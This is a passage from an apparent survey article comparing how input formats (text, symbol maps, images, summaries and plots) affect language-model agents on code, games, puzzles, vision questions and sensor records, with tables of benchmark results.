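The quotation marks in the error indicate that the readings are still text after the split. Python compares text character by character, so it ranks `9.50` above `28.01` because 9 comes after 2. Changing the last line to `return max(readings, key=float)` makes Python compare the readings as numbers, and the test passes. A strong model would probably notice this bug just by reading the code, but running the test confirms it either way.

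Models predict the output of short programs well. CRUXEval, a standard test of this, uses Python functions that are 3 to 13 lines long. *CWM* (2025) describes a Meta model trained on records of running programs. The model scored 94% on CRUXEval when it reasoned in words and 88% when it predicted the execution line by line. In *Debugging code world models* (2026), text outputs made up 46% of the test but 73% of such a model's wrong answers. Tokenization may contribute to these errors, since a model doesn't receive text as separate characters.

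Models do worse on code from real projects than on CRUXEval. *CodeSense* (2025) tested three small open models on such code, and the best of them scored 37%, compared with 75% on CRUXEval.

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) tested newer models on 400 cases, mostly from programming contests. The models couldn't run code. Each one predicted a program's output for a shorter and a longer input, then the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it.

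| Model | Output, shorter input | Output, longer input | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |

In one case, the shorter input makes a program run a loop 5 times and the longer one 1,002 times. A longer input also changes the values and the path through the program, so length alone may not explain the drop in accuracy. Models did worst on a long routine from a network-analysis library, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 6 of 120 answers right and the other models got none right.

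### When running the code helps

A computer runs a loop with 1,002 iterations as reliably as one with 5, and programs have the same advantage in processing long JSON responses. But fixing a bug often doesn't require knowing an exact value. An agent that notices the temperatures are sorted as text in `hottest` can fix the bug without knowing which temperature the program would print. In *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 64% of bugs when it could run code freely and 63% when it couldn't run any. Without running code, it used 56% fewer tokens and 48% less time.

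Running code also settles only the cases the agent runs. If the test for `hottest` had used only two-digit temperatures, such as 21.50 and 28.01, it would have passed despite the bug. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test program can return the exit code for success after finding no tests, so an agent should check how many tests ran before it trusts the result.

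## Game states in sentences, symbols and maps

An agent that plays a game usually gets one description of the position per turn, whereas a coding agent can open another file when it needs more detail. Software writes the game description, so researchers can change its format while keeping the game and the model the same. Wong and colleagues did this with eight open models of 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Sentences were the safest format for these models, and symbols sometimes made an otherwise good player play badly. Stronger models from 2026 often do better with a map made of symbols, but how they keep track of earlier turns can affect their scores just as much.

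### Three games and one position

In Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves three disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 7 moves, and agents were allowed 30. In Messenger, the agent has 10 moves to collect a message on a grid and carry it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The game uses synonyms, so the manual may mention a wizard where the observation lists a mage. BabyAI has five tasks in simulated rooms, such as opening a door or putting one object next to another, and allows up to 128 moves for each.

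Here is the opening position of Hanoi, with disk 0 the smallest:

| Format | The position |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Peg A holds disks 2, 1 and 0, from bottom to top. Pegs B and C are empty. |
| Tagged list | `A: \|bottom, [2, 1, 0], top\|`, then the same for B and C |
| Dictionary | `{"A": [2, 1, 0], "B": [], "C": []}` |
| Matrix | `[[2, 1, 0], [-1, -1, -1], [-1, -1, -1]]` |

Every row of the matrix must have three numbers, so −1 fills the empty places. All four formats contain the whole position, so a program could convert any of them into the others.

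### Sentences against symbols

The table shows average scores on Hanoi, where 1 is a completed game. The score seems to be the share of disks that reach the target peg, since some models score exactly 0.33 or 0.67 in every run.

| Model | Sentence | Tagged list | Dictionary | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| LLaVA 7B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
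| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Llama 3.3 70B, the best player, lost more than half its score when it received the game state as a dictionary or a matrix instead of a sentence. It played only five runs per format, but its scores within each of these three formats varied too little for chance to explain the drop.

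Some of the errors were misreadings. Models given the matrix mistook the padding value −1 for a disk. LLaVA 7B, given the dictionary, kept trying to move disks from empty pegs. DeepSeek-R1 14B correctly used the dictionary's empty brackets to rule out illegal moves, and its score rose from 0.33 to 0.45. That gain is less certain than Llama's loss. The standard deviations were 0.12 and 0.18 over ten runs, so the difference is less than two standard errors, and Wong and colleagues don't mark it as significant.

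They suggest that dictionaries suit models with a lot of code or structured output in their training, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives this little support. Qwen2.5-VL scored the same with sentences and dictionaries, and the only gain marked as significant was for the tiny LLaVA-Phi3. Llama 3.3 70B also had plenty of code in its training data, yet it lost the most. The significance marks also need some caution, because one is attached to Llama 3.1 8B's tagged-list score, which rounds to the same 0.13 as its sentence score.

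Formats mattered less in Messenger. A fully symbolic grid, with letters for the entities and a legend, lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 0.58 to 0.39 and Llama 3.3's from 0.45 to 0.40. Agents given the grid often couldn't work out which letter was the enemy and which the goal, probably because the manual describes those roles in words.

Adding coordinates to the sentences lowered DeepSeek-R1's score to 0.44, and agents often walked away from their target. The published example lists the row before the column, so a model that reads the coordinates in the more common order, horizontal position first, would turn the wrong way.

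DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 0.75, with sentences that included its own position. In the published examples, those sentences give the direction and distance of each object, while the ordinary ones give only the distance, so the gain may come from the extra information rather than the format.

### Full history or a 25-token summary

Wong and colleagues also varied how agents learn about earlier turns. In one version, the prompt contained every past observation and action. In the other, the same model wrote a summary of at most 25 tokens after each turn, which replaced the history. These summaries are much shorter than the lists of page changes that helped web agents.

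The published averages for Hanoi and Messenger need converting before anyone can compare them with the scores above. Taken literally, they show Llama 3.3 playing Hanoi perfectly with summaries. But the table also lists an average of exactly 1 with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is impossible if 1 is the maximum. The numbers fit the rest of the paper almost exactly if the table's lowest average became 0 and its highest became 1. For Hanoi, the conversion back is

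original score ≈ 0.12 + 0.55 × published score

This turns Llama 3.3's published full-history score of 0.66 into 0.48, the same as its tagged-list score above. It also explains why Qwen3-VL 32B has a summary score of 0.98 in one table and 0.65 in another. Here are the converted scores, accurate to about 0.01:

| Model | Hanoi, history | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, history | Messenger, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
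| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Summaries still helped all five models on Hanoi, where the next move depends only on the current position. But Llama 3.3's supposedly perfect score is 0.67, no better than its score with sentences and the full history.

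In Messenger, the two largest models did slightly worse with summaries. Some summaries were too vague, such as one from Llama 3.1 8B that mentioned three nearby entities but omitted their distances. In BabyAI, weaker models sometimes recorded that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and then stopped early. Results there were mixed; on the simplest task, LLaVA-Phi3 rose from 7 successes in 25 runs to 13, while LLaVA 7B fell from 18 to 11.

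The summaries shorten the acting prompt, but they also add compute that is easy to overlook, because writing them takes a second model call each turn, and that call reads the full history.

### A perfect summary

A summary can fail because the model writes it badly or because the model can't use it. To separate these causes, Wong and colleagues replaced the model's own summary with the exact position and goal of each Hanoi game, supplied by the game software. Each model played five runs per condition.

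| Model | Full history | Own summary | Perfect summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

LLaVA-Phi3 evidently couldn't use even a correct summary. The other two models gained most from switching from the full history to their own summaries, and a little more from better-written ones. With so few runs, DeepSeek-R1's final gain of 0.08 could be noise. It scored 0.57 with perfect information, so most of its remaining errors come from planning.

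The current observation already contains the whole Hanoi position, so the perfect summary adds almost no information. It removes the old moves and repeats the position in another form, and either change could explain the gain. In the study of mobile-network tables, repeating a table in a second format also helped Llama 3.1 8B.

### Images and self-drawn maps

Wong and colleagues then gave four models that accept images some extra help with space. In one condition, the prompt included a picture of the current view. In another, the model had to draw a small map out of text characters before choosing its move, a technique called visualization-of-thought. All conditions kept the text observation and the summary. These are the shares of BabyAI runs that succeeded:

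| Task | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: text | + image | + own map | Qwen3-VL 32B: text | + image | + own map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 96% | 96% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Open a door | 0% | 0% | 32% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Pick up an object | 24% | 28% | 68% | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Pick up, then go to | 32% | 48% | 32% | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Put one next to another | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

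The larger model had only 10 runs per task and the smaller one had 25, but a rise from 1 success in 10 to 10 in 10 is unlikely to be luck. Most of the changes from adding an image are small enough to be due to chance.

Maps helped little in the other two games. In Messenger, LLaVA 7B's score fell from 0.47 to 0.38 when it drew maps. Its maps used `#` for both walls and a dangerous airplane, and `E` for both an object and the direction east. In Hanoi, LLaVA 7B's score rose from 0.19 to 0.39, but Qwen3-VL 32B's dropped slightly.

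### Why drawing a map might help

A self-drawn map contains no facts the model didn't already have. Wong and colleagues argue that drawing it helps because it forces the model to work out where things are, one object at a time. To test this, they had three models do a task that involved picking up an object, and gave them a correct map drawn by the game software. Qwen2.5-VL 7B succeeded in 6 of 25 runs without a map, 17 with its own map and 4 with the correct one. The two LLaVA models gained almost nothing from either map.

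This fits their explanation, since the correct map did not help the one model that benefited from drawing. But the ordinary prompt asked for an action and then a reason, while the map prompt asked for a map, notes and reasoning before the action. A model writes its output in order, so in the ordinary prompt the reason came too late to affect the move. Some or all of the gain could therefore come from reasoning before acting rather than from drawing a map. A prompt that asked for reasoning first but no map would settle this, but Wong and colleagues don't report one. They do acknowledge that the software's map may have used an unfamiliar layout.

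The grid-world benchmark Agentick shows how much reasoning before acting can help. Its scores run from 0 for random moves to 1 for a purpose-built program. On text grids, Qwen3.5 4B scored 0.023 when it had to answer with an action alone, and 0.228 when it was told to reason for two to four sentences first, without being asked to draw anything.

In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what goes wrong between reading a board and choosing a move. They gave each model the same boards from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets, as images and as text grids. From text, Qwen3-VL 32B correctly predicted what kind of result a single move would have only 28.7% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A smaller Qwen3-VL model trained to reason before answering got 81.0%.

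Four of the five open models had this trouble with the rules, and three of those four applied them correctly 89% to 98% of the time when told what was in the two cells ahead of the player. Those three knew the rules but couldn't pick out the relevant cells from a whole board. Drawing a map might help them find those cells, but so might any other reasoning that names the nearby cells before the move. The evidence so far supports Wong and colleagues' broader claim that working through the position matters, but it doesn't show that drawing a map is essential.

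### Ready-made maps for stronger models

In Agentick, every Qwen model in the comparison scored higher with text grids than with sentences, the reverse of the usual order in Wong and colleagues' games. Qwen3.5 4B, for example, scored 0.228 with grids and 0.181 with sentences.

The sentences leave out a lot, though. In the published example, the agent stands near the western edge of a room 11 cells wide, and the text places the goal 11 steps to its right, outside the room, when it is really eight columns to the right and three rows down. The sentences also omit the inner walls, which the grid shows. An agent could hardly plan a route from that description, so the result mostly reflects missing information.

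Agentick also provides little evidence about how format affects strong models. The models tested on both formats had at most 4 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model received only grids and had just 100 output tokens per turn for reasoning and action together.

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of strong models on Craftax, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources and descends through nine floors. Craftax's original text format lists the 99 cells around the player by coordinates, with entries such as `-3, -1: tree`. The GlyphBench format shows the same cells as rows of symbols with a legend. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward with the symbol map, 3.7% with pictures and 0.3% with the coordinate list. Two other versions of GPT-5.6 also did best with the map.

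The formats differ less in content here than in Agentick. The coordinate list gives more detail about terrain, because the map uses one symbol for both grass and path, but only the map format includes the player's absolute position. Each average comes from five episodes, so the figures are rough.

A list of 99 coordinates is also an unusually awkward way to describe a place. Maps had a smaller advantage over the more natural descriptions in BALROG, a collection of games that includes BabyAI. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested five models on four of those games, and the map raised 12 of the 20 average scores, left 5 unchanged and lowered 3. GPT-6 Astra's largest gain, from 65% to 85%, came in a dungeon game whose original format already included a text map, so the symbols or the layout of the other information must matter as well.

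These results show that a ready-made map can help a model that reasons well enough to use it, even though a correct map didn't help Qwen2.5-VL 7B.

### Text or images for stronger models

Text also beat images for some strong models, though the advantage is no longer general. *VisGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5's success rate was often three to four times as high when puzzles were drawn in text instead of shown as images. A matchstick puzzle was the exception, probably because its large digits, built from many small characters, were distorted.

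In Zhang and colleagues' Sokoban test, GPT-6.1 solved 85.3% of levels from text and 81.3% from images when it could see the board again every few moves. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 84.0% from text and 87.1% from images. The format hardly mattered for these two models, and their remaining failures came from planning.

Text can still make a model's decisions more consistent. *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) gave models the same positions from Sokoban and another grid game several times. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated answers disagreed with each other 35.4% of the time when it saw screenshots and 6.4% of the time when it read text.

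Some models do better with both images and text. In the open-world game used by *LiveCraft* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 38.4 with screenshots alone, 38.6 with text alone, and 55.8 with screenshots and a short readout of its position, health and inventory. Three other systems did best with text alone, so the screenshots seem to have distracted them more than they helped.

### Memory in ARC-AGI-3

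ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and remember them. Its scores compare the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need on their first attempt. In the benchmark's official software, GPT-5.6 Sol received each 64 × 64 frame as a grid of numbers and scored 13.3. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the grids with images, and the score rose to 47.3.

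Memory may explain much of this apparent advantage for images. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. This limit leaves room for about 40 grids, and a single action can return up to seven. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 with text grids.

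An image of a frame takes about 308 tokens, compared with roughly 4,000 for a text grid, so images may have helped partly by leaving more room for the game's history. Han and colleagues also built software that stores every frame and lets the model look back at earlier ones. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.0 with images and about the same with text grids, but it used 30.7 million tokens per game with images and 71.9 million with grids.

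The newest models still depend on what they carry over between turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning setting when it could keep only its own notes. It developed a compact shorthand for them, with entries such as `P=(24,20), empty, facing west`. It scored 98.6% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning and summarized long conversations. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with only its notes and 98.0% with the preserved reasoning and summaries.

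## Photographs, diagrams and text shown as images

Photographs can contain small, blurred and half-hidden objects, unlike the large, clean squares in the frames of a puzzle game. An agent that checks stock on a shelf or reads a gauge has to get these details right every time. The best models of late 2026 answer nearly all easy questions about images correctly on a single try, but they still make mistakes often enough to matter over repeated use. Extra reasoning usually prevents fewer of these errors than it does with text. Models can generally read printed text from an image, sometimes using half as many tokens, but they don't always use it as well as text they receive as characters.

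### Easy questions that some model had failed

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected questions that people find easy and models sometimes get wrong. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote four variants of it, changing details such as names or layout, and at least one model also had to get each variant wrong at least once. Four people answered each starting question without tools, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three answered correctly. After removing ambiguous questions and one variant from each family, they had 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 316 of the questions include an image.

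One image shows a group of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word: green, yellow, white, blue and blue. Models from several companies failed both. Missing one faint wisp of steam changes the first answer by one, and 173 of the exam's 303 counting errors were near misses like this.

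Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers on a different benchmark. One question shows a photograph of a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered that there was too little space. In another photograph, horses pull a plough by taut chains, and all three models described the chains as slack. Each model gave the same wrong answer on all three attempts. These questions also require some inference about the scene, so the errors may not come from perception alone.

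### One correct answer or sixteen

Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six attempts at each question, with no tools. On a single try, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time. A stricter measure estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct attempts out of six, and C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from n, the family's score is

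[C(c₁, 4) × C(c₂, 4) × C(c₃, 4) × C(c₄, 4)] / C(6, 4)⁴

A single error in a family's 24 attempts cuts the family's score to one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at that question avoid the error. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

The table shows the best five and two others. The last two columns give the sixteen-answer score at low and the highest reasoning effort, for mostly text-based questions on mathematics and following rules, and for vision questions.

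| Model | Single try | All sixteen right | Mathematics and rules, low / highest | Vision, low / highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 57.2% / 98.3% | 83.7% / 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 57.2% / 96.0% | 84.3% / 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 95.8% / 97.5% | 81.8% / 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 91.7% / 92.5% | 75.4% / 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 55.1% / 97.5% | 66.8% / 69.9% |
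| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% | 85.5% / 93.3% | 62.1% / 47.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 43.9% / 85.3% | 35.9% / 55.7% |

Individual people were right on 90.8% of their attempts at the final starting questions, so the best models are at least as accurate as a person overall. Nobody tested whether people would stay consistent across sixteen attempts. But people and models found different questions hard. Vision was the main category where people did best and models did worst.

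An AI judge attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, and a second judge put the share at 72%. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. Questions with images make up 58% of the exam, so they would produce most of the errors even if they were no harder than the rest. The six weakest of the 18 models gave about two thirds of the wrong answers, so the 73% mostly reflects their errors. But images are harder for strong models too. The top nine scored 83% to 97% on the sixteen-answer measure with text alone, and 64% to 89% with images.

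### How the selection affects the scores

The exam includes only questions that at least one model had already failed, so it is harder than a random sample of easy questions. A model that scores 97% on it should get fewer than 3% of ordinary questions of the same kind wrong. When the researchers cut each family to four questions, they usually dropped the variant that models passed most often, unless another variant had a flaw. This made the exam slightly harder.

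Some questions may have qualified by chance. If five models each answer a question correctly 97% of the time, there is still a 46% chance of at least one error in their twenty attempts. Other questions expose a weakness that many models share. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed one variant, while the other three caused few errors.

The selection is least fair to the models the researchers used to find the questions. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the collection was complete, so the selection should distort their ranking less.

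In 2024, vision models were known for failing simple geometry tasks, such as judging whether two circles overlap. Kelly and colleagues asked fairly similar spatial questions, including some on shapes and how objects fit together, though they didn't repeat those tests. On the sixteen-answer measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.1% on the spatial questions, while the small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 5.7%. The strongest models thus no longer generally fail simple spatial questions, but small models remain unreliable.

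### Why more reasoning helps less with images

Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort improved its score by 42 points on mathematics and rules, and by 3 points on vision. Across all 18 models, extra effort added an average of 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 points on counting objects.

A model can return to the exact words of a text and check each step. When the input is an image, a part of the model called the vision encoder typically turns patches of the image into tokens once, before the reasoning starts. If the encoder has blurred two keys on a ring into one shape, a model that reasons for longer will count the same shape again, because by the data processing inequality, reasoning can't restore detail that the encoder has lost.

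Missing details probably explain only some of the errors. A model that never received a detail it needed should get the question wrong every time, apart from lucky guesses. On average, only about half of the shortfall on the sixteen-answer measure came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. These figures include text questions, but they suggest that the encoder often preserves the necessary detail in a form the model uses unreliably.

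Reasoning can help in those cases. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points on vision from extra reasoning effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision without reasoning, 30.5% with a little and 29.2% with a lot, so most of the benefit may come from the first bit of reasoning. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen lost 14 points at its highest effort. Vision has only 51 families, so differences of a few points mean little.

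### Resolution, cropping and zooming

Resizing can remove a detail before the encoder receives it, as with the thermometer digits that shrank from 30 pixels to about 11. If the agent's software instead crops a 1,000 × 750 region around the thermometer from the original 3,840 × 2,160 file, the digits keep their 30 pixels and the crop takes about 970 tokens with 28-pixel patches. But the crop covers only 9% of the photograph, so it may not show which room or machine the thermometer belongs to. Sending the whole photograph as well supplies that context but uses more tokens.

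A model can make such crops itself if it has a tool for them. After viewing the whole picture, it calls the tool on a region and receives that region as a new image. Unlike further reasoning, this can add information, because the tool crops the original file. If the software has kept only the shrunken copy, enlarging it can make the digits cover more patches but cannot restore the lost pixels. The model also has to choose the right region, which is difficult if it missed the object in the whole picture. Zooming also cannot reveal a key that is completely hidden behind another.

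Zooming should help most with small print and distant objects, and less when a model confuses left with right. Kelly and colleagues allowed no tools, so their scores don't show how many errors an agent could fix by zooming in.

### The same text as characters and as pixels

Words in a photograph or screenshot reach the model as pixels, including any command written on a sign. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, tested what this changes by giving seven models identical questions as text and as an image of that text. In a third condition, the model first transcribed the image and then answered from its own transcript. These are scores on grade-school mathematics problems for five of the models:

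| Model | Text | Image | Transcript of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3 8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 87.9% |

Qwen3-VL 8B could evidently read the problems in the images, since it solved nearly all of them from its own transcripts. It failed when given images because it stopped working through the steps. Its responses averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images.

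A training experiment supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on its own correct text solutions, paired with images of the problems, and its image score rose to 92.7%. They left the vision encoder unchanged, so it must already have preserved the words, and the language model had to learn to reason from them. With the blurred keys, by contrast, the encoder loses the detail, and training the language model alone could not recover it.

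Oddly, a sixth model in the experiment, Pixtral 12B, solved only 3.8% of the problems from text but 75.9% when the researchers gave it the image and told it to transcribe and solve the problem in one response. The prompt's effect on its reasoning probably explains the low text score more than its mathematical ability does. Transcribing first isn't a safe default, because it lowered GPT-5.2's score by 28 points.

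The appearance of the text also matters. Changing the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points. A handwriting font lowered accuracy the most, even though two models that the researchers checked could transcribe it with few errors. On science questions, most models handled half the original resolution but did much worse below that.

Images of pages from scientific papers gave better results than text. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% with text to 77.3% with images. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the many PDF pages in models' training data, but they converted only the relevant pages to images, so the image version may also have contained less irrelevant material. Five of six models did worse with images than with text on Wikipedia pages.

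Other studies attribute more of the loss to reading errors. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found an average loss of 15.2% when text-only questions became images, and 10.5% when the questions already came with another picture. Tests with separate transcription programs suggest that misread text is an important cause. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual concepts in a text with pictures. Models lost 13.5 points with one picture and around 20 with more. Reasoning models lost less, but changing the prompt didn't reduce the loss. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, recommend prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. The tasks differ, so both findings could hold.

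There may also be a cause inside the network. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) replaced image tokens with the text tokens closest in meaning, and the model then attended much more to those positions. The proposed explanation is that the meaning of image tokens is already formed when they enter the model, so the model processes them less.

### Compressing long text into images

An image's token count depends on its size, not its word count, so putting text in small print can reduce the tokens it takes up. In *Text or Pixels?*, Li, Lan and Zhou (2025) tested two models on 100 long passages each, asking them to find a number hidden in each passage. They increased the amount of text in an image of fixed size until accuracy fell more than three points below the score with plain text. The table shows the most text each image could hold before accuracy fell that far.

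| Model | Image size | Tokens as text | Tokens as image | Correct, text | Correct, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 600 × 800 | 1,272 | 783 | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 750 × 1,000 | 2,352 | 1,258 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 600 × 800 | 1,290 | 635 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 750 × 1,000 | 2,369 | 998 | 100% | 98% |

Showing text as images saved 38% to 58% of the tokens across the sizes tested, but accuracy fell sharply beyond the limit. Qwen finished 22% to 34% sooner with images, while GPT-4.1 mini took two to three times as long despite the fewer tokens. In a separate test on news articles, images cut GPT-4.1 mini's input from 693 tokens to 225, and its summaries overlapped slightly less with the reference summaries, scoring 15.3 instead of 16.3.

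Finding a number is an easy test, because the model only has to match a few words. *VTCBench* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added questions that share few words with the passage. For example, the answer to "Who has been to Paris?" might depend on a sentence about someone climbing the Eiffel Tower. The images used half as many tokens as the text. The columns give the passage length in text tokens.

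| Model and format | Find a fact, 1K | Find a fact, 32K | Infer, 1K | Infer, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, text | 98.9% | 95.6% | 94.2% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, images | 95.2% | 79.6% | 23.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B, images | 97.2% | 81.3% | 23.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5, images | 81.9% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 22.7% |

On short passages, the Qwen vision models found facts almost as well as the text model but were far worse at inference. The comparison changes the model as well as the format, so it can't show exactly how much using images lowers performance. A stronger model seems to lose much less. On a more varied version of the test, Gemini 3 Pro scored nearly as well with images as with plain text.

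Some systems compress text much further. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that recovers more than ten text tokens from each image token. *LatentPress* (2026) ran that model at 73, 111 and 273 tokens per page. The text itself took about 6.5 times as many tokens as the 111-token setting.

A model that reads text from an image can guess a blurred word from the rest of the sentence, so accurate output doesn't prove that the image preserved every word. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tested this by corrupting sentences and words so that context no longer helped. DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20%, and it relied more on guessing when it had fewer image tokens. It also failed completely at around 10,000 text tokens.

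Much of what an agent has to copy exactly has no surrounding context that would reveal a misreading. A wrong character in an order number, a password or a temperature of 28.01 °C looks as plausible as the right one. An agent should therefore keep these values as text and use images mainly for long prose that it probably won't need word for word. *RAGOCR* (2026) describes a system that divides its context in a similar way, turning distant and less important text into images and keeping the most recent text as ordinary tokens.

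## Sensor records as numbers, summaries or plots

Sensor records consist mostly of exact values, which is normally a reason to keep them as text, but sensors produce so many readings that text quickly becomes impractical. Designers often give the model summary statistics or a plot instead. Models usually do better with a plot than with a long list of readings, although few comparisons have changed only the format. Plots are most useful for recognizing shapes and movements, while programs are better for exact values.

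### One minute of motion data

The motion sensor in a phone or smartwatch typically has six channels: acceleration along three axes and rotation around three. At 100 readings a second, one minute yields

100 × 6 × 60 = 36,000 values

*KairosVL* (Si, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o uses 5 to 8 tokens per value, so this minute of data would take 180,000 to 288,000 tokens. A plot of 5,400 × 1,800 pixels took only about 1,400 tokens. Each token would have to cover about 7,000 pixels, so the model almost certainly receives a shrunken copy. Even at full size, the plot has too few pixel columns to separate the 6,000 readings on each channel, so it can show the shape of a movement but not every number.

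Condensing the readings first lets a record of the same size cover much more time. *SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) reduced smartwatch data to 26 features per minute, such as heart rate and step count. A whole day is then 37,440 values, about as many as one minute of raw motion data, but writing them as text still takes more than 200,000 tokens.

### A hundred days of home monitoring

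*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested three formats on records from people with dementia. Sensors in their homes recorded heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and movement between rooms. Models summarized 100 records, each covering one person for one day.

To score the summaries, the researchers first used fixed rules to find abnormal events, when a vital sign left its normal range, such as 90 to 140 mmHg for systolic blood pressure. A separate score covered sustained events, which lasted at least 30 minutes.

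In the first format, the model received the readings as text. In the second, it received the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of each measurement, along with flags for abnormal values. In the third, it received plots with the normal limits marked. GPT-4o-mini also rated each summary's clarity from 1 to 5.

| Input | Model | Abnormal events mentioned | Sustained events mentioned | Clarity |
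|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw numbers | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0% | 3.27 |
| Raw numbers | Llama 3 8B | 0.0% | 0% | 4.00 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma 3 12B | 0.0% | 0% | 1.70 |
| Raw numbers | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 0% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 0% | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 40% | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 20% | 1.87 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 60% | 1.79 |
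| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 100% | 2.71 |

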